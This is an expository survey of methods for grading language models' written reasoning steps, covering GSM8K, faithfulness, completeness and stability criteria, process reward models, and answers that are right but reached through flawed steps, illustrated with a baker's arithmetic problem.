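# Grading a language model's reasoning from its written steps: faithfulness, completeness and stability

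## Rationales, GSM8K and the case for grading written steps

A language model produces text one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time. It computes each token in one run of the network, called a forward pass, over the question and whatever it has already written. Given an arithmetic problem, a model can write the answer immediately or write some working first. Researchers call this working a chain of thought, or a rationale when they take it as an explanation of the answer. Graders can mark the rationale as well as the answer, as a teacher would, but researchers disagree about how much that mark reveals about the way the model reached its answer.

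Suppose a baker fills 6 trays with 12 rolls each, sells 45 rolls and packs the rest in bags of 9. How many bags does the baker fill? The steps are 6 × 12 = 72, 72 − 45 = 27 and 27 ÷ 9 = 3, so the answer is 3 bags.

### Two kinds of written working

The older kind comes from prompting. In *Chain-of-Thought Prompting Elicits Reasoning in Large Language Models*, Wei, Wang and colleagues (2022) placed eight solved problems, each with its steps, ahead of a new question. Large models then wrote steps in the same style, with no change to the network. On GSM8K, a set of school maths problems, the solve rate of the largest models they tried more than doubled. In two controls, LaMDA, a Google model with 137 billion parameters, either wrote only a row of dots before answering or gave its working after the answer. Both times it did about as well as with no working at all. So on average the content of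 the steps helped, and so did their position ahead of the answer, but this doesn't show whether any particular answer needed the steps above it.

There is also a theoretical reason to expect written steps to help. *Measuring AI Reasoning* (Nwadike, Iklassov and colleagues, 2026) points out that a forward pass has a fixed depth, so it cannot carry out a search whose length depends on the problem. Writing gets round this limit because each written result, such as "72", becomes input to every later pass. The paper cites a proof that an idealised transformer (the standard architecture) with *t* tokens of working can simulate *t* steps of any Turing machine, the textbook model of a general computer. The argument is strongest for long problems. The baker's problem may be short enough for a large model to solve without writing anything.

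Reasoning models learned to write their working in a different way. *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) describes how the Chinese company DeepSeek trained one. A first version, R1-Zero, wrote 16 attempts at each question. A rule checked the final answers, and training made the attempts that scored above their group's average more likely. The reward depended only on whether the answer was right and whether the working was between a pair of tags, not on what the working contained. During training, accuracy on the 2024 AIME, an American high-school mathematics competition, rose from 15.6% to 77.9%. The working grew to hundreds or thousands of tokens, with checks, fresh starts and frequent use of the word "wait". It also mixed languages and was hard to read. For the later R1, DeepSeek added a reward for keeping to one language, even though this slightly reduced performance.

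A prompted chain of thought imitates the worked examples in its prompt, so it tends to be short and to look like a textbook solution. A reasoning model, by contrast, may write that 6 × 12 is 62, then redo the product and get 72. The grader then has to decide whether the 62 counts as an error.

### GSM8K and the last number

The baker's problem imitates those in GSM8K, a dataset that Cobbe, Kosaraju and colleagues at OpenAI released with *Training Verifiers to Solve Math Word Problems* (2021). The dataset contains about 8,500 word problems, 7,500 for training and 1,000 for testing. By the original count, each problem takes two to eight steps of elementary arithmetic, and a bright middle-school pupil should be able to solve them all. *TinyGSM* (2023) gives slightly different figures, 8,800 problems and up to 11 steps. Contractors wrote the problems and other contractors solved them. According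 to *Holistic Evaluation of Language Models* (2022), a problem was included only if the two answers matched. Cobbe and colleagues estimated that fewer than 2% of the problems contain errors serious enough to invalidate them.

Every problem comes with a solution in ordinary sentences. The writers were told to explain their work as fully as they could, in whatever style they liked, and Cobbe and colleagues expected the solutions to reveal something about the "internal monologues" of language models. In one printed example, also about baking, Beth makes 4 batches of 2 dozen cookies and 16 people share them. The solution goes from 8 dozen to 96 cookies to 6 per person.

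The usual score checks only the final answer. Cobbe and colleagues scored one solution per test problem this way, and *Holistic Evaluation of Language Models*, which runs many models through many benchmarks, likewise looks for an exact match. A model can therefore get full marks for writing nonsense about the rolls, as long as it ends with "3". Cobbe and colleagues also trained a verifier, a second model that ranks candidate solutions, on labels based only on final answers, and they warned that some solutions with flawed reasoning would pass as correct. They found that writing out the steps improved accuracy. A model with 6 billion parameters solved 20.6% of the problems when it wrote out its solution and 5.2% when they trained it to give the answer directly.

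In 2021, checking only the final answer on GSM8K was enough to tell models apart. Cobbe and colleagues extrapolated that a model would need 10<sup>16</sup> parameters to reach 80% through fine-tuning alone. Two years later, *TinyGSM* reported that small models had passed 80% with a verifier. The benchmark is now easy for strong models, and a score alone does little to distinguish them.

Nwadike and colleagues make a broader case for grading the steps. They argue that different processes can lead to the same answer, such as "3 bags". A model that has seen three problems of the GSM8K type may have to work out the fourth, they suggest, while one that has seen ten thousand can complete the next from familiar patterns. If the test problem itself was in the training data, the model can recall the answer. The developers of many leading models keep the weights and internal states private, but written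 steps at least give outsiders something to inspect, and anyone can recompute 72 − 45. Process reward models, which score each step of a solution, apply the same idea in training.

### From good steps to good reasoning

A grader of the baker's problem could be judging the answer, the text or the process. The answer is the number 3, and the text is the three lines of arithmetic. The process is whatever happened in the network that led to "3" rather than another number, including the passes that produced the text. Graders can see the answer and the text, but when they say that a model "reasons well", they usually mean the process.

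It is natural to pass from the text to the process. *Propositional Interpretability in Artificial Intelligence* (2025) compares chains of thought with a person thinking out loud, which often, though not always, gives some insight into how the person is reasoning. Wei and colleagues called the chain of thought "an interpretable window" into the model's behaviour, and added in the same sentence that a full account of the computation behind an answer remained an open question. The window has proved more popular than the caveat. Spelled out, the step from text to process needs something like these premises:

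1. The steps are correct, and the grader was right to mark them correct.
2. The answer depended on them.
3. They leave out nothing decisive.
4. The same would happen on similar problems.

Therefore the model reasoned well.

Grading the text directly tests only premise 1. Even if the three lines about the rolls are flawless, premise 2 fails if the model had settled on 3 before it wrote them, perhaps because it had seen a near copy of the problem, and would have answered 3 whatever the lines contained. Premise 3 fails if the prompt included a stray note giving the answer as 3 and the model relied on the note without mentioning it. Hint tests plant such notes on purpose. Changing the number of rolls sold from 45 to 36 tests premise 4. The same steps should now give 4 bags. If the model gets 5, or gets 4 by steps that make no sense, the first solution was poor evidence of a method.

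These premises can hold or fail in most combinations. *Faithfulness as Information Flow* (2026) notes, for instance, that the answer can depend on a chain of thought that omits important information from the prompt. If the answer did not depend on the written steps, the model may still have computed it soundly in its forward passes, but a good mark for the steps is not evidence that it did.

### Where the criteria come from

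Most of the vocabulary for premises 2 to 4 comes from research on explaining neural networks. Much of that research studied other kinds of explanation, such as a score for each word or pixel of the input.

Faithfulness is the broadest term. In *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, Jacovi and Goldberg (2020) distinguish it from plausibility. An explanation is plausible if people find it convincing, and faithful if it accurately represents the reasoning process behind the prediction. They give the example of a judge who sees a program's forecast that a defendant will reoffend, along with an explanation, and assumes the explanation gives the program's actual grounds. In that situation, a convincing but unfaithful explanation may be the worst case. They also reject human judgement as a test of faithfulness, because people who understood the model well enough to judge would not need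 the explanation. Nor should a test rely on the correct answers, since wrong predictions need faithful explanations as much as right ones do. Faithfulness is therefore distinct from step correctness. If a model calculates 6 × 12 as 74, writes 74 and uses it in later steps, the written step is wrong but may still be faithful.

Jacovi and Goldberg thought strict faithfulness was unattainable because any explanation simplifies what it explains. They called instead for assessing how faithful explanations are on particular tasks and inputs. Premise 2 covers the causal part of the idea.

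Completeness has a more exact ancestor. Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017), in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks*, wanted to divide a network's output among its inputs. Let *F* be the network, *x* the input and *x*′ a neutral baseline, such as an all-black image. An attribution gives each input feature *i* a share *a<sub>i</sub>*, and it is complete if the shares add up to the whole change in output:

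*a*<sub>1</sub> + … + *a<sub>n</sub>* = *F*(*x*) − *F*(*x*′)

An attribution is complete when its shares sum to the change in output, but more than one attribution can meet this condition. The same paper gives an example. Let *F* be the smaller of two numbers, with baseline (0, 0) and input (1, 3), so that the output rises from 0 to 1. The method of Sundararajan and colleagues assigns the whole rise to the first number, while a rival method from the economics of cost-sharing assigns half to each. Both sets of shares sum to 1. A rationale has no shares to add up, so a complete one is instead required to state every factor that made a decisive difference. This requirement is vaguer than the equation, and more than one rationale can likewise satisfy it.

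Stability entered the list with Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola (2018), in *Towards Robust Interpretability with Self-Explaining Neural Networks*, who asked explanations to be explicit, faithful and stable. By stable they meant that similar inputs should get similar explanations. To measure it, they searched near a given input for the neighbour that made the ratio

(change in explanation) ÷ (change in input)

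as large as possible; a high maximum means an unstable explanation. Several popular methods did badly. In one test they added faint noise to a picture of a handwritten digit. The classifier's probability for its prediction moved by no more than 0.0001, while the explanations changed visibly.

Stability may not always be a virtue. In a companion paper, *On the Robustness of Interpretability Methods* (2018), Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola themselves ask whether an explanation should be stable when the model is not. *ExSum* (2022) gives the example of a decision tree that sends an input of 2.99 down one branch and 3.01 down another. Because the tree treats these close inputs quite differently, faithful explanations of the two results must also differ. For rationales, it is therefore sensible to require that the text change if and only if the answer changes.

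### No common standard

No accepted test for rationales combines faithfulness, completeness and stability, and papers use even these terms differently. A survey, *Evaluating Step-by-step Reasoning Traces* (2025), sorts the criteria in use into groundedness, validity, coherence and utility, none of which concerns the process inside the model. *FACT-E* (2026) uses "faithfulness" to mean that each written step follows logically from the one before, which is closer to step correctness. A rationale can score high on faithfulness in that sense even if it had no bearing on the answer.

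This problem predates rationales. In *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness*, Shanklin, Němeček and Biega (2026) examined three established measures for explanations that select or score parts of the input. For each pair of measures, they constructed a case in which the two rank the same explanations in opposite order. One measure keeps only the selected words and checks that the prediction holds, while another deletes those words and checks that the prediction weakens. If either of two words is enough for the prediction, selecting just one passes the first check but fails the second, because the other word still supports the prediction. Shanklin and colleagues conclude that faithfulness is a shared but incompletely specified idea, and that anyone measuring it must justify how they specify it. Their proof does not cover chains of thought, but faithfulness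 seems unlikely to be easier to define for free text than for a list of words.

The most direct attempt at a list for rationales comes from Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability*, who propose four conditions:

- **Causal relevance.** Each step matters to the conclusion. If a grader can replace a step with its negation and the answer stays put, the step was irrelevant.
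- **Causal dependence.** The conclusion rests on the stated reasoning as a whole, and the text is no rationalisation after the fact.
- **Completeness.** The text discloses all the critical causes of the conclusion. It need not describe every internal operation.
- **Soundness.** The steps meet the standards of correct reasoning for their subject, such as logic or law.

Soundness corresponds to premise 1, completeness to premise 3, and relevance and dependence together cover premise 2. None of the four conditions corresponds to premise 4. Barez and colleagues say that a complete rationale lets one predict the model's behaviour, but they don't separately require the reasoning to stay the same on a second run or when the problem is reworded. They call the four conditions jointly necessary for faithfulness, but they also say that soundness is not a strict requirement, because the model can itself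 reason incorrectly. The second statement seems better, for the reason shown in the example of the 74 rolls. Soundness belongs in the case for good reasoning, as a condition separate from faithfulness.

### How many papers rely on faithful rationales

Barez and colleagues also tried to measure how often researchers take faithfulness for granted. They collected the 1,000 most recent papers on the preprint server arXiv, from 30 April 2024 to 5 June 2025, that mentioned chains of thought in the abstract and had at least eight pages. From each they extracted the abstract, parts of the introduction and conclusion, and the sentences around words such as "interpretability" or "transparency". They then used OpenAI's GPT-4o to sort the papers into five levels, instructing it to identify which of a paper's claims would become false if chains of thought did not reflect the model's computation. Papers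 at level 0 make no claim that the chain of thought explains the model, those at level 1 make the claim only as rhetoric, and those at level 2 show the text to people as an explanation without building on it. At level 3 a method depends on the text being a true account of the process, and at level 4 a safety or deployment argument does.

It placed 18.6% of the papers at level 3 and 3.1% at level 4, so the central claims of 21.7% rely on the rationale being faithful. (An earlier version of the study by Barez and colleagues, from July 2025, had put the share that treat chains of thought as an interpretability technique at about 25%.) The share was higher in medicine (14 of 35 papers) and in work on autonomous robots (14 of 37), though both groups are small. The share did not decline over the period.

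The 21.7% figure is too high as a count of papers that openly claim faithful rationales, unless GPT-4o missed about as many such papers as it wrongly included. In one of the researchers' own checks, a person classified 100 of the papers without seeing GPT-4o's labels. The two agreed to within one level on 80%, but GPT-4o put ten papers at level 3 or 4 that the person had placed lower. If GPT-4o assigned those levels about as often in this sample as in the full set, it gave them to about 22 papers, and the person disagreed on nearly half.

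Nine of those ten papers used the chain of thought inside a method, for example as a reward signal, without claiming that it explained anything. GPT-4o's instructions listed "rewarding or verifying individual reasoning steps" as a form of reliance on faithfulness, while the human annotator counted only explicit claims. Whether GPT-4o or the annotator was right depends on what the step grades were for. A developer who rewards "6 × 12 = 72" because it is true needs premise 1, but one who rewards it because it shows the model reasoning well also needs premise 2, even if the paper never uses the word "interpretable".

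## Step correctness and how it is graded

Premise 1 requires the written steps to be correct and the grader to be right in marking them correct. A step is correct if it is true and follows from the problem and the earlier steps, whatever the model did internally. Even for the baker's problem, where anyone can recompute 6 × 12, a grader, whether a person or a program, has to decide where one step ends and the next begins, which labels a step can get, how to assign them, and how to combine them into one grade. Each of these decisions can change a rationale's grade.

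### Cutting the text into steps

The baker's solution seems to have three steps, one for each equation, but models' solutions are not always so easy to divide. According to *Evaluating Step-by-step Reasoning Traces*, graders usually start a new step at every sentence or blank line, but a model's layout depends on the examples in its training data, so the same rule produces long steps for one model and short steps for another. Lightman, Kosaraju and colleagues (2023), in *Let's Verify Step by Step*, avoided the problem by training their model to put each step on its own line. Xia, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating Mathematical Reasoning Beyond Accuracy*, relied on the markers each model wrote, such as "Step 1:" or a double line break.

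The same text with the same mistake can get different credit depending on how a grader splits it into steps. Suppose a model writes "6 × 12 = 72. 72 − 45 = 37. 37 ÷ 9 is just over 4, so 4 bags." The subtraction is wrong, since 72 − 45 is 27. A grader who splits at full stops finds the first error in step 2 of 3 and gives credit for step 1. If the model put the first two sentences on one line and the third on the next, a grader who splits at line breaks finds the error in step 1 of 2 and gives no credit.

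In *ReCEval*, Prasad, Saha and colleagues (2023) tested how much the choice of step boundaries affects grading. They planted errors in written deductions and measured how well their correctness score correlated with them, where 0 means no relation and 1 a perfect one. For one type of error, which they call a swap, the correlation was 0.28 when each claim counted as a step, 0.38 when each sentence did, and 0.13 when the whole rationale was one step. Sentences worked best for swaps, although a single line of algebra can contain several inferences.

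### Choosing the labels

The simplest scheme has two labels, right and wrong. Lightman and colleagues used three for PRM800K: positive, neutral and negative, often written +1, 0 and −1. The dataset contains about 800,000 step labels on 75,000 solutions to competition mathematics problems from the MATH dataset. Labellers were to mark a step positive if it was reasonable, correct, easy to verify and moved the solution forward. A step that met the first three conditions but didn't move the solution forward was neutral, and any other step was negative. In the baker's problem, "6 × 12 = 72" would be positive, "The baker has some rolls to pack" neutral and "72 − 45 = 37" negative.

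A true step therefore also gets a negative label if it is hard to check. *VersaPRM* (2025), which extends step grading beyond mathematics, has a similar rule. Its labels are GOOD, OK and BAD, and a step that takes extensive effort to verify is BAD. OK covers correct steps that add little, including encouragement such as "Good job!".

Graders also need a rule for grading the steps after an error. The PRM800K labellers mostly stopped at the first negative step, since one error is enough to make a solution incorrect. *AutoPRM* (2024) counts every step from the first significant error onwards as incorrect, using a definition of such errors from Uesato and colleagues (2022). *VersaPRM* counts a later step as GOOD if it corrects the mistake. A rule that stops at the first error suits the tidy solutions of 2023 better than the working of reasoning models, which often write something like "6 × 12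 is 62", then "wait", then 72. *AutoPRM*'s rule marks every step from the 62 onwards as incorrect, while *VersaPRM*'s gives one BAD step and then GOOD ones.

### Comparing steps with a reference solution

GSM8K supplies a written solution to every problem, so a program can compare a model's steps with it. In *Math-Shepherd*, Wang, Li and colleagues (2023) tested a baseline rule that accepts a step if the number it computes also appears in a reference solution. For the baker's problem, the reference numbers are 72, 27 and 3. A model could instead reason that 72 rolls would fill 8 bags, that the 45 sold rolls would have filled 5, and that 8 − 5 = 3. These steps are all correct, but the rule would reject the first two because 8 and 5 are not among the reference numbers.

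The number rule matched Wang and colleagues' hand labels on 75.0% of 160 GSM8K steps. A looser method, in which a language model checks whether the reference implies the step, matched 61.3% or 75.6% of the labels, depending on the model. Xia and colleagues reject comparison with a single reference because many different solutions can reach the same answer.

### Human labels and labels from resampling

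A person can accept the 8 − 5 route. To keep the PRM800K labellers from favouring one path, Lightman and colleagues showed them the correct final answer but no reference solution. To qualify, labellers had to match the researchers' labels on at least 75% of 30 screening questions. Because labelling was expensive, the researchers mostly chose solutions that their current grader rated highly but whose final answer was wrong. Only 14.2% of the labelled solutions reached the correct answer, although 73.1% of the individual steps were correct. In most cases, the labellers could therefore tell from the final answer that the solution contained an error, which makes the task easier than checking a solution whose answer is right.

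Lightman and colleagues used the labels to train a process reward model, which estimates the probability of each label at every step of a solution. The model can grade solutions that people haven't labelled, but it learned mainly from convincing mistakes made by one generator based on GPT-4.

Wang and colleagues did without human labels. They cut a solution off after a given step and had a second model, the completer, continue it *N* times. They then computed one of two labels:

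soft label = (continuations that reach the right answer) ÷ *N*

hard label = 1 if at least one continuation reaches the right answer, otherwise 0

If seven of eight continuations after "6 × 12 = 72" reach the correct answer, 3, the soft label is 0.875 and the hard label is 1. After "6 × 12 = 62", perhaps one continuation in eight corrects the error and still reaches 3. The soft label drops to 0.125, but the hard label is still 1. If each continuation recovers with probability 0.1, the wrong step gets a hard label of 1 with probability 1 − 0.9<sup>*N*</sup> for *N* continuations, which is 34% for four and 57% for eight.

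The experiments showed the same tendency. Hard labels agreed with human labels on 86% of the 160 steps at *N* = 4, but agreement fell as *N* rose above 4, which Wang and colleagues attributed to wrong steps being marked correct. They still trained their grader on hard labels with *N* = 8, because hard labels fit easily into ordinary language-model training and soft labels produced a grader of about the same quality.

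Both labels measure a step's potential to lead to the right answer, which is how Wang and colleagues define a good step, rather than its correctness. This potential depends on the completer, so a correct step in a hard problem gets a 0 if the completer cannot get from it to the right answer. The labels were also markedly worse when the researchers removed the test questions from the completer's training data, so a step's label partly reflects how well the completer had already learned the problem.

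### Scores that need no reference

Golovneva, Chen and colleagues (2022), in *ROSCOE*, wanted scores that work without a reference solution or a known answer. They began with a list of nine error types, including wrong arithmetic, repetition, missing steps and invented facts, and built 18 scores, most of which need only the problem and the rationale. Many of the scores turn each sentence into a vector, so that sentences with similar meanings point in similar directions. The alignment of step *h* with the problem's sentences *s*<sub>1</sub>, *s*<sub>2</sub>, … is

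(1 + the largest cosine between *h* and any *s<sub>j</sub>*) ÷ 2

Golovneva and colleagues call the average of this over all steps "faithfulness", but it measures how closely the steps match the wording of the problem, not whether they reflect the model's process. Another score is 1 minus the highest probability of contradiction between any two steps, as estimated by a language-inference model.

The scores tracked errors that the researchers had planted very well, with correlations above 0.9 on several datasets. On GSM8K solutions that experts had judged, the best variant reached a correlation of 0.64 for the error type it tracked best. No fixed threshold worked across datasets. A threshold that picked out repetition in one dataset would have flagged almost every solution in another, including those with no repetition.

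*ReCEval* divides each step into claims. It checks whether the conclusion follows from the premises in the same step, and whether it contradicts the problem or an earlier conclusion. It also scores informativeness, the amount that a step helps to predict the answer:

gain of step *i* = log *p*(answer | steps 1 to *i*) − log *p*(answer | steps 1 to *i* − 1)

If adding the step "72 − 45 = 27" raises the probability of the answer "3" from 0.2 to 0.6, the gain is log 3, or about 1.1. Repeating the step adds roughly nothing. A separate model computes these probabilities for the answer the rationale reaches, whether or not that answer is correct.

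On the expert-judged GSM8K solutions, *ReCEval*'s correlation with overall quality was 0.36, compared with 0.28 for the best group of *ROSCOE* scores. *ROSCOE* did better on arithmetic errors, with a correlation of 0.44 compared with 0.32 for *ReCEval*. Methods built to judge prose are thus weak at catching simple arithmetic errors such as "72 − 45 = 37", which Prasad and colleagues acknowledge a calculator would handle better.

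### Validity and redundancy

Xia and colleagues returned to the human labels. Their grader, ReasonEval, trained on PRM800K, gives every step three probabilities that add up to 1, and computes two scores from them:

validity = *p*(positive) + *p*(neutral)

redundancy = *p*(neutral)

If the baker's last step gets 0.5 for positive, 0.1 for neutral and 0.4 for negative, its validity is 0.6 and its redundancy 0.1. A solution's validity is its lowest step validity, and its redundancy is its highest step redundancy.

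Xia and colleagues tested the validity score on 159 solutions to MATH problems. All had correct final answers, but 83 contained a wrong step. They report the chance that the grader ranks a randomly chosen sound solution above a randomly chosen flawed one, so guessing would score 50%. The best version of ReasonEval scored 90.8%. On a separate set of 300 solutions, half of them with needless steps, no version scored above 65.6% for redundancy. Wrong steps are evidently much easier to detect than needless ones, which Xia and colleagues attribute to redundancy being ambiguous.

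Xia and colleagues also compared the two sources of training labels, using the same base model. Human labels from PRM800K gave 85.1% on the test of validity, and resampled labels from *Math-Shepherd* gave 77.3%. Wang and colleagues had found that the resampled labels did better when the grader had to pick the best of many solutions to a MATH problem. The resampled data was four times as large and came from models like the ones under test. The comparison by Xia and colleagues is more relevant to premise 1, because a grader can pick a solution with the right answer without knowing which step went wrong in the others.

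### Combining the step scores

Suppose a grader gives the baker's three steps scores of 0.9, 0.95 and 0.6. Two rules for combining them are common:

product: 0.9 × 0.95 × 0.6 = 0.513

minimum: 0.6

Lightman and colleagues multiply the step scores and treat the product as the probability that every step is correct. This is valid if each score is the probability that a step is correct given that all earlier steps are correct. Labels that stop at the first error fit this interpretation, because the grader is then trained only on steps whose earlier steps were all labeled correct.

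Multiplying the step scores penalizes long solutions, because every score below 1 lowers the product. Twenty steps at 0.96 each give 0.44, less than the baker's 0.513, although none of the twenty is doubtful. Taking the minimum reverses the ranking, 0.96 against 0.6, because only the worst step counts. The minimum therefore doesn't distinguish one weak step from several. Scores of 0.6, 0.6 and 0.6 also have a minimum of 0.6, while their product is 0.216. Averaging would give the baker's solution 0.82, with two good steps obscuring a poor one.

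The minimum is the more popular rule. *ReCEval*, *Math-Shepherd* and *Verifiable Counterfactual Supervision for Process Reward Models* (2026) all use it. There is little evidence for preferring it. Lightman and colleagues had their grader choose the best of 1,860 solutions to each of 500 problems. The grader chose a correct solution for 78.2% of the problems with the product and 77.6% with the minimum, a difference of three problems. Xia and colleagues report that the minimum detects wrong steps far better than an average does. However, their figures for the average are the same for all seven models as those they report elsewhere for a different change to the scoring, so at least one set is probably a copying error.

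The rule hardly matters, then, when a grader only has to pick the best of many solutions. It matters more when there is a fixed pass mark. With a pass mark of 0.55, the baker's solution fails under the product but passes under the minimum.

### GSM8K in 2026

In 2023, Wang and colleagues got 93.3% of GSM8K's final answers right with DeepSeek-67B, an open model, by using their grader to select among 256 attempts at each problem. *Valid ≠ Necessary* (Lee and Yu, 2026) reports 82.0% for Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, a small model from 2024, without this selection. Cobbe and colleagues estimate that fewer than 2% of the problems are seriously flawed, which puts the practical ceiling just below 100%.

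Near that ceiling almost every solution gets the same mark, so any remaining differences between models must be in the working. *MR-GSM8K* (Zeng, Chen and colleagues, 2023) makes this case by asking models to grade solutions. The model reads a GSM8K problem with a proposed solution, decides whether the solution is correct, finds the first wrong step and explains the error. DeepSeek-V2 and Claude 3 Sonnet were close to GPT-4 at solving GSM8K problems, but the gaps grew to more than 20 points when they graded solutions. The test also includes reversed problems, which give the answer and hide one of the inputs. A reversed version of the baker's problem would give the 3 bags and ask how many rolls the baker sold.

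A score on *MR-GSM8K* measures how well a model grades someone else's steps, so a high score does not show that the model's own steps are good. Scores vary widely among smaller models. *Towards Reasoning Ability of Small Language Models* (2025) reports 55.6 for Qwen2.5-32B and 4.0 for Mistral-7B.

### Testing the graders

*ProcessBench* (2024) tests graders on 3,400 solutions, half of them with correct final answers, to problems from GSM8K, MATH and two olympiad-level collections. The grader must name the first wrong step or declare the solution free of errors. Its score is the harmonic mean of two accuracies, *a* on flawed solutions and *b* on sound ones:

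F1 = 2*ab* ÷ (*a* + *b*)

A grader that passes everything gets *b* = 100% but *a* = 0, so its score is 0. According to *From LLM Reasoning to Autonomous AI Agents* (2025), the process reward models of the time generally did poorly on problems harder than those in GSM8K and MATH, often worse than general-purpose models that were just prompted to criticise the solution. Human labels still seem to help, since *Learning Process Rewards via Reasoning State Propagation* (2026) reports very low scores on *ProcessBench* for a grader trained on automatically generated substitutes for step labels.

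In *ProcessBench*, human annotators found a wrong step in only 7 of 200 GSM8K solutions with correct answers (3.5%), but in 51.8% of such solutions from Omni-MATH, the hardest collection. Step correctness on GSM8K is therefore close to its ceiling when the answer is right, and grading steps instead of answers reveals much more on hard problems than on easy ones.

*PRMBench* (2025) tests process reward models on more than whether a step is right. It covers simplicity, which concerns redundant steps, as well as soundness and sensitivity. Lee and Yu examine redundancy in more detail with RIV-GSM8K, which adds over 20,000 valid but needless steps to 7,473 GSM8K solutions. Some of these steps repeat or paraphrase an earlier one, some split a calculation into tiny pieces, and others argue in a circle or state something true but irrelevant. GPT-4o wrote all of them except the plain repetitions.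 When Lee and Yu checked 30 examples of each of the four types GPT-4o wrote, all the circular steps met the required conditions, but four of the split calculations did not.

Most graders accepted the added steps. Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-72B, a large process reward model, accepted 84% of the plain repetitions and 90% of the irrelevant steps. ReasonEval's largest version accepted only 3% of the irrelevant steps but 78% of the repetitions. Accepting a repetition is hardly a failure for a model trained to judge correctness, since "6 × 12 = 72" is still true when repeated. It is harder to excuse in ReasonEval, which has a score for redundancy.

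Lee and Yu's own method, CAID, removed or merged every repetition, but it kept only 48% to 58% of the original human-written steps unchanged and marked nearly all the others for merging into shorter ones. To check that nothing essential was lost, they used CAID to shorten Llama's own GSM8K solutions and had Llama work out the answers again from the shortened text. Accuracy fell only from 82.0% to 81.1% with 31% fewer tokens, while deleting half the steps at random lowered it to 66.7%. This suggests that a shorter text is enough to recover the answer once the longer one has been written, but it doesn't show that Llama could have found the answer without writing the longer text first.

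### What the grades cover

A solution to the baker's problem can fail each of the four criteria in *Evaluating Step-by-step Reasoning Traces* separately.

| Criterion | What it requires of a step | A failure in the baker's problem | Where graders look for it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Groundedness | It agrees with the information in the problem | "The baker fills 7 trays" | Alignment scores of Golovneva and colleagues |
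| Validity | It contains no error of logic or calculation | "72 − 45 = 37" | PRM800K labels; the validity score of Xia and colleagues |
| Coherence | Earlier steps supply what it needs | "Divide the 27 by 9", before any step has produced 27 | Seldom graded separately from validity |
| Utility | It helps to reach the right answer | "72 is an even number" | Resampled labels of Wang and colleagues; informativeness in Prasad and colleagues |

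Graders can judge validity most reliably, at least in arithmetic. Coherence is harder to judge because it depends on what a reader can fill in alone. In one example from the survey, one group of annotators marked the statement "A part of something is present in that something" as a necessary step, and another group marked it as unnecessary. Utility is no easier to judge. *PRO-Step* (2026), which grades the steps of models that search for information, compared one model's labels with those of a stronger model. On a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect, their agreement was 0.82 for steps that give an answer. It was 0.12 for reasoning steps, which the models judged on whether they added anything new and useful, though reasoning steps made up only a tenth of the sample.

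So a high grade for validity is reasonable evidence for premise 1 on a problem like the baker's, while a high grade for utility is weaker evidence of anything. None of the four criteria provides evidence about premise 2. For reasoning about documents, Pham, Le and Luu (2026) distinguish in *GRACE* between "context faithfulness" (whether the source text supports a step) and "process faithfulness" (whether the step reflects how the model decided). They point out that a step can have either one without the other.

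The limit exists because the graders receive only the problem, the text and, in some cases, the right answer or a reference solution. Even when *Math-Shepherd* resamples, a separate completer continues the text, whichever model wrote it. Suppose two models write the same three lines about the rolls, one because it worked out the answer and the other because it had memorized the 3 from its training data. None of these methods has a basis for grading them differently if it is applied to both in the same way.

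## Right answers reached through wrong steps

A grader who checks only the final answer would give full marks to both of these solutions to the baker's problem:

- 6 × 12 = 62. The baker sells 35 rolls. 62 − 35 = 27, and 27 ÷ 9 = 3.
- 6 × 12 = 81. 72 − 45 = 27, and 27 ÷ 9 = 3.

In the first solution, the product and the number of rolls sold are both 10 too low, so the two errors cancel. Every later number follows from the ones already written, so the text may be an accurate record of bad reasoning. In the second, the model writes 81 for 6 × 12 but never uses it. The next line uses the correct product, 72, without comment, which is a silent correction. The 72 cannot have come from the 81, so the model probably worked out 6 × 12 again in a forward pass, or had the right value all along and wrote the wrong one.

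Both solutions fail premise 1, but they suggest different things about the process.

### Early counts

In one of the first checks, Wei and colleagues read 50 rationales in which LaMDA had reached the right answer to a GSM8K problem. They found only one that reached it through incorrect reasoning. Seven of the 50, including that one, were imperfect in some way, but the flaw in one of the seven was only a true but irrelevant statement.

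They did not take this as proof that right answers generally come from sound reasoning. A GSM8K answer can be any number, so a model rarely guesses it by luck, and they expected more lucky answers on tasks with few options. Consistent with that expectation, Kojima, Gu and colleagues (2022), in *Large Language Models are Zero-Shot Reasoners*, read 50 rationales with right answers to CommonsenseQA, a multiple-choice test of everyday knowledge, and judged 22% of the rationales incorrect.

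### Final-answer error and trace error

Uesato, Kushman and colleagues (2022), in *Solving math word problems with process- and outcome-based feedback*, measured the gap on GSM8K more systematically. They reported two rates:

final-answer error = (problems with a wrong final answer) ÷ (all problems)

trace error = (right answers with at least one wrong step) ÷ (right answers)

Trace error excludes wrong answers because a simple check of the answer already catches them. Here, a step counts as wrong if it states something incorrect or if the model would have to undo it to reach the correct solution.

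People did the labelling. Of 91 candidates, 21 passed a qualifying test. They saw the problem, GSM8K's own solution and the model's solution, and marked the first major mistake, if there was one. For each of ten models, Uesato and colleagues collected two sets of labels on 200 solutions with right answers. Four of the ten show the pattern:

| How the model learned, and how it chose among 96 attempts | Final-answer error | Trace error (range) |
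|---|---|---|
| From its own attempts that reached the right answer; majority vote | 23.5% | 19.8% (7.9–31.7) |
| From GSM8K's written solutions; majority vote | 22.3% | 11.4% (4.8–18.0) |
| From GSM8K's written solutions; a reward model chose | 14.8% | 4.4% (0.6–8.3) |
| The same, plus reinforcement learning against the reward model | 12.7% | 3.4% (0.0–6.8) |

The first two models got almost the same share of answers wrong, but the one that had learned only from its own correct answers had far more flawed steps in the reasoning behind its correct answers. Final-answer accuracy would not have revealed this difference.

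The paper's headline result is a fall in trace error from 14.0% to 3.4%. Only the 3.4% comes from the new labels, because the annotators labelled just the ten new models. Uesato and colleagues attribute the 14.0% to earlier papers on Google's PaLM-540B, including the one by Wei and colleagues. It is also exactly 7 in 50, the share of imperfect rationales in the hand check of LaMDA. If the 14.0% comes from that check, the headline result compares different models under different definitions of an error. The differences within the table are better evidence than the headline result.

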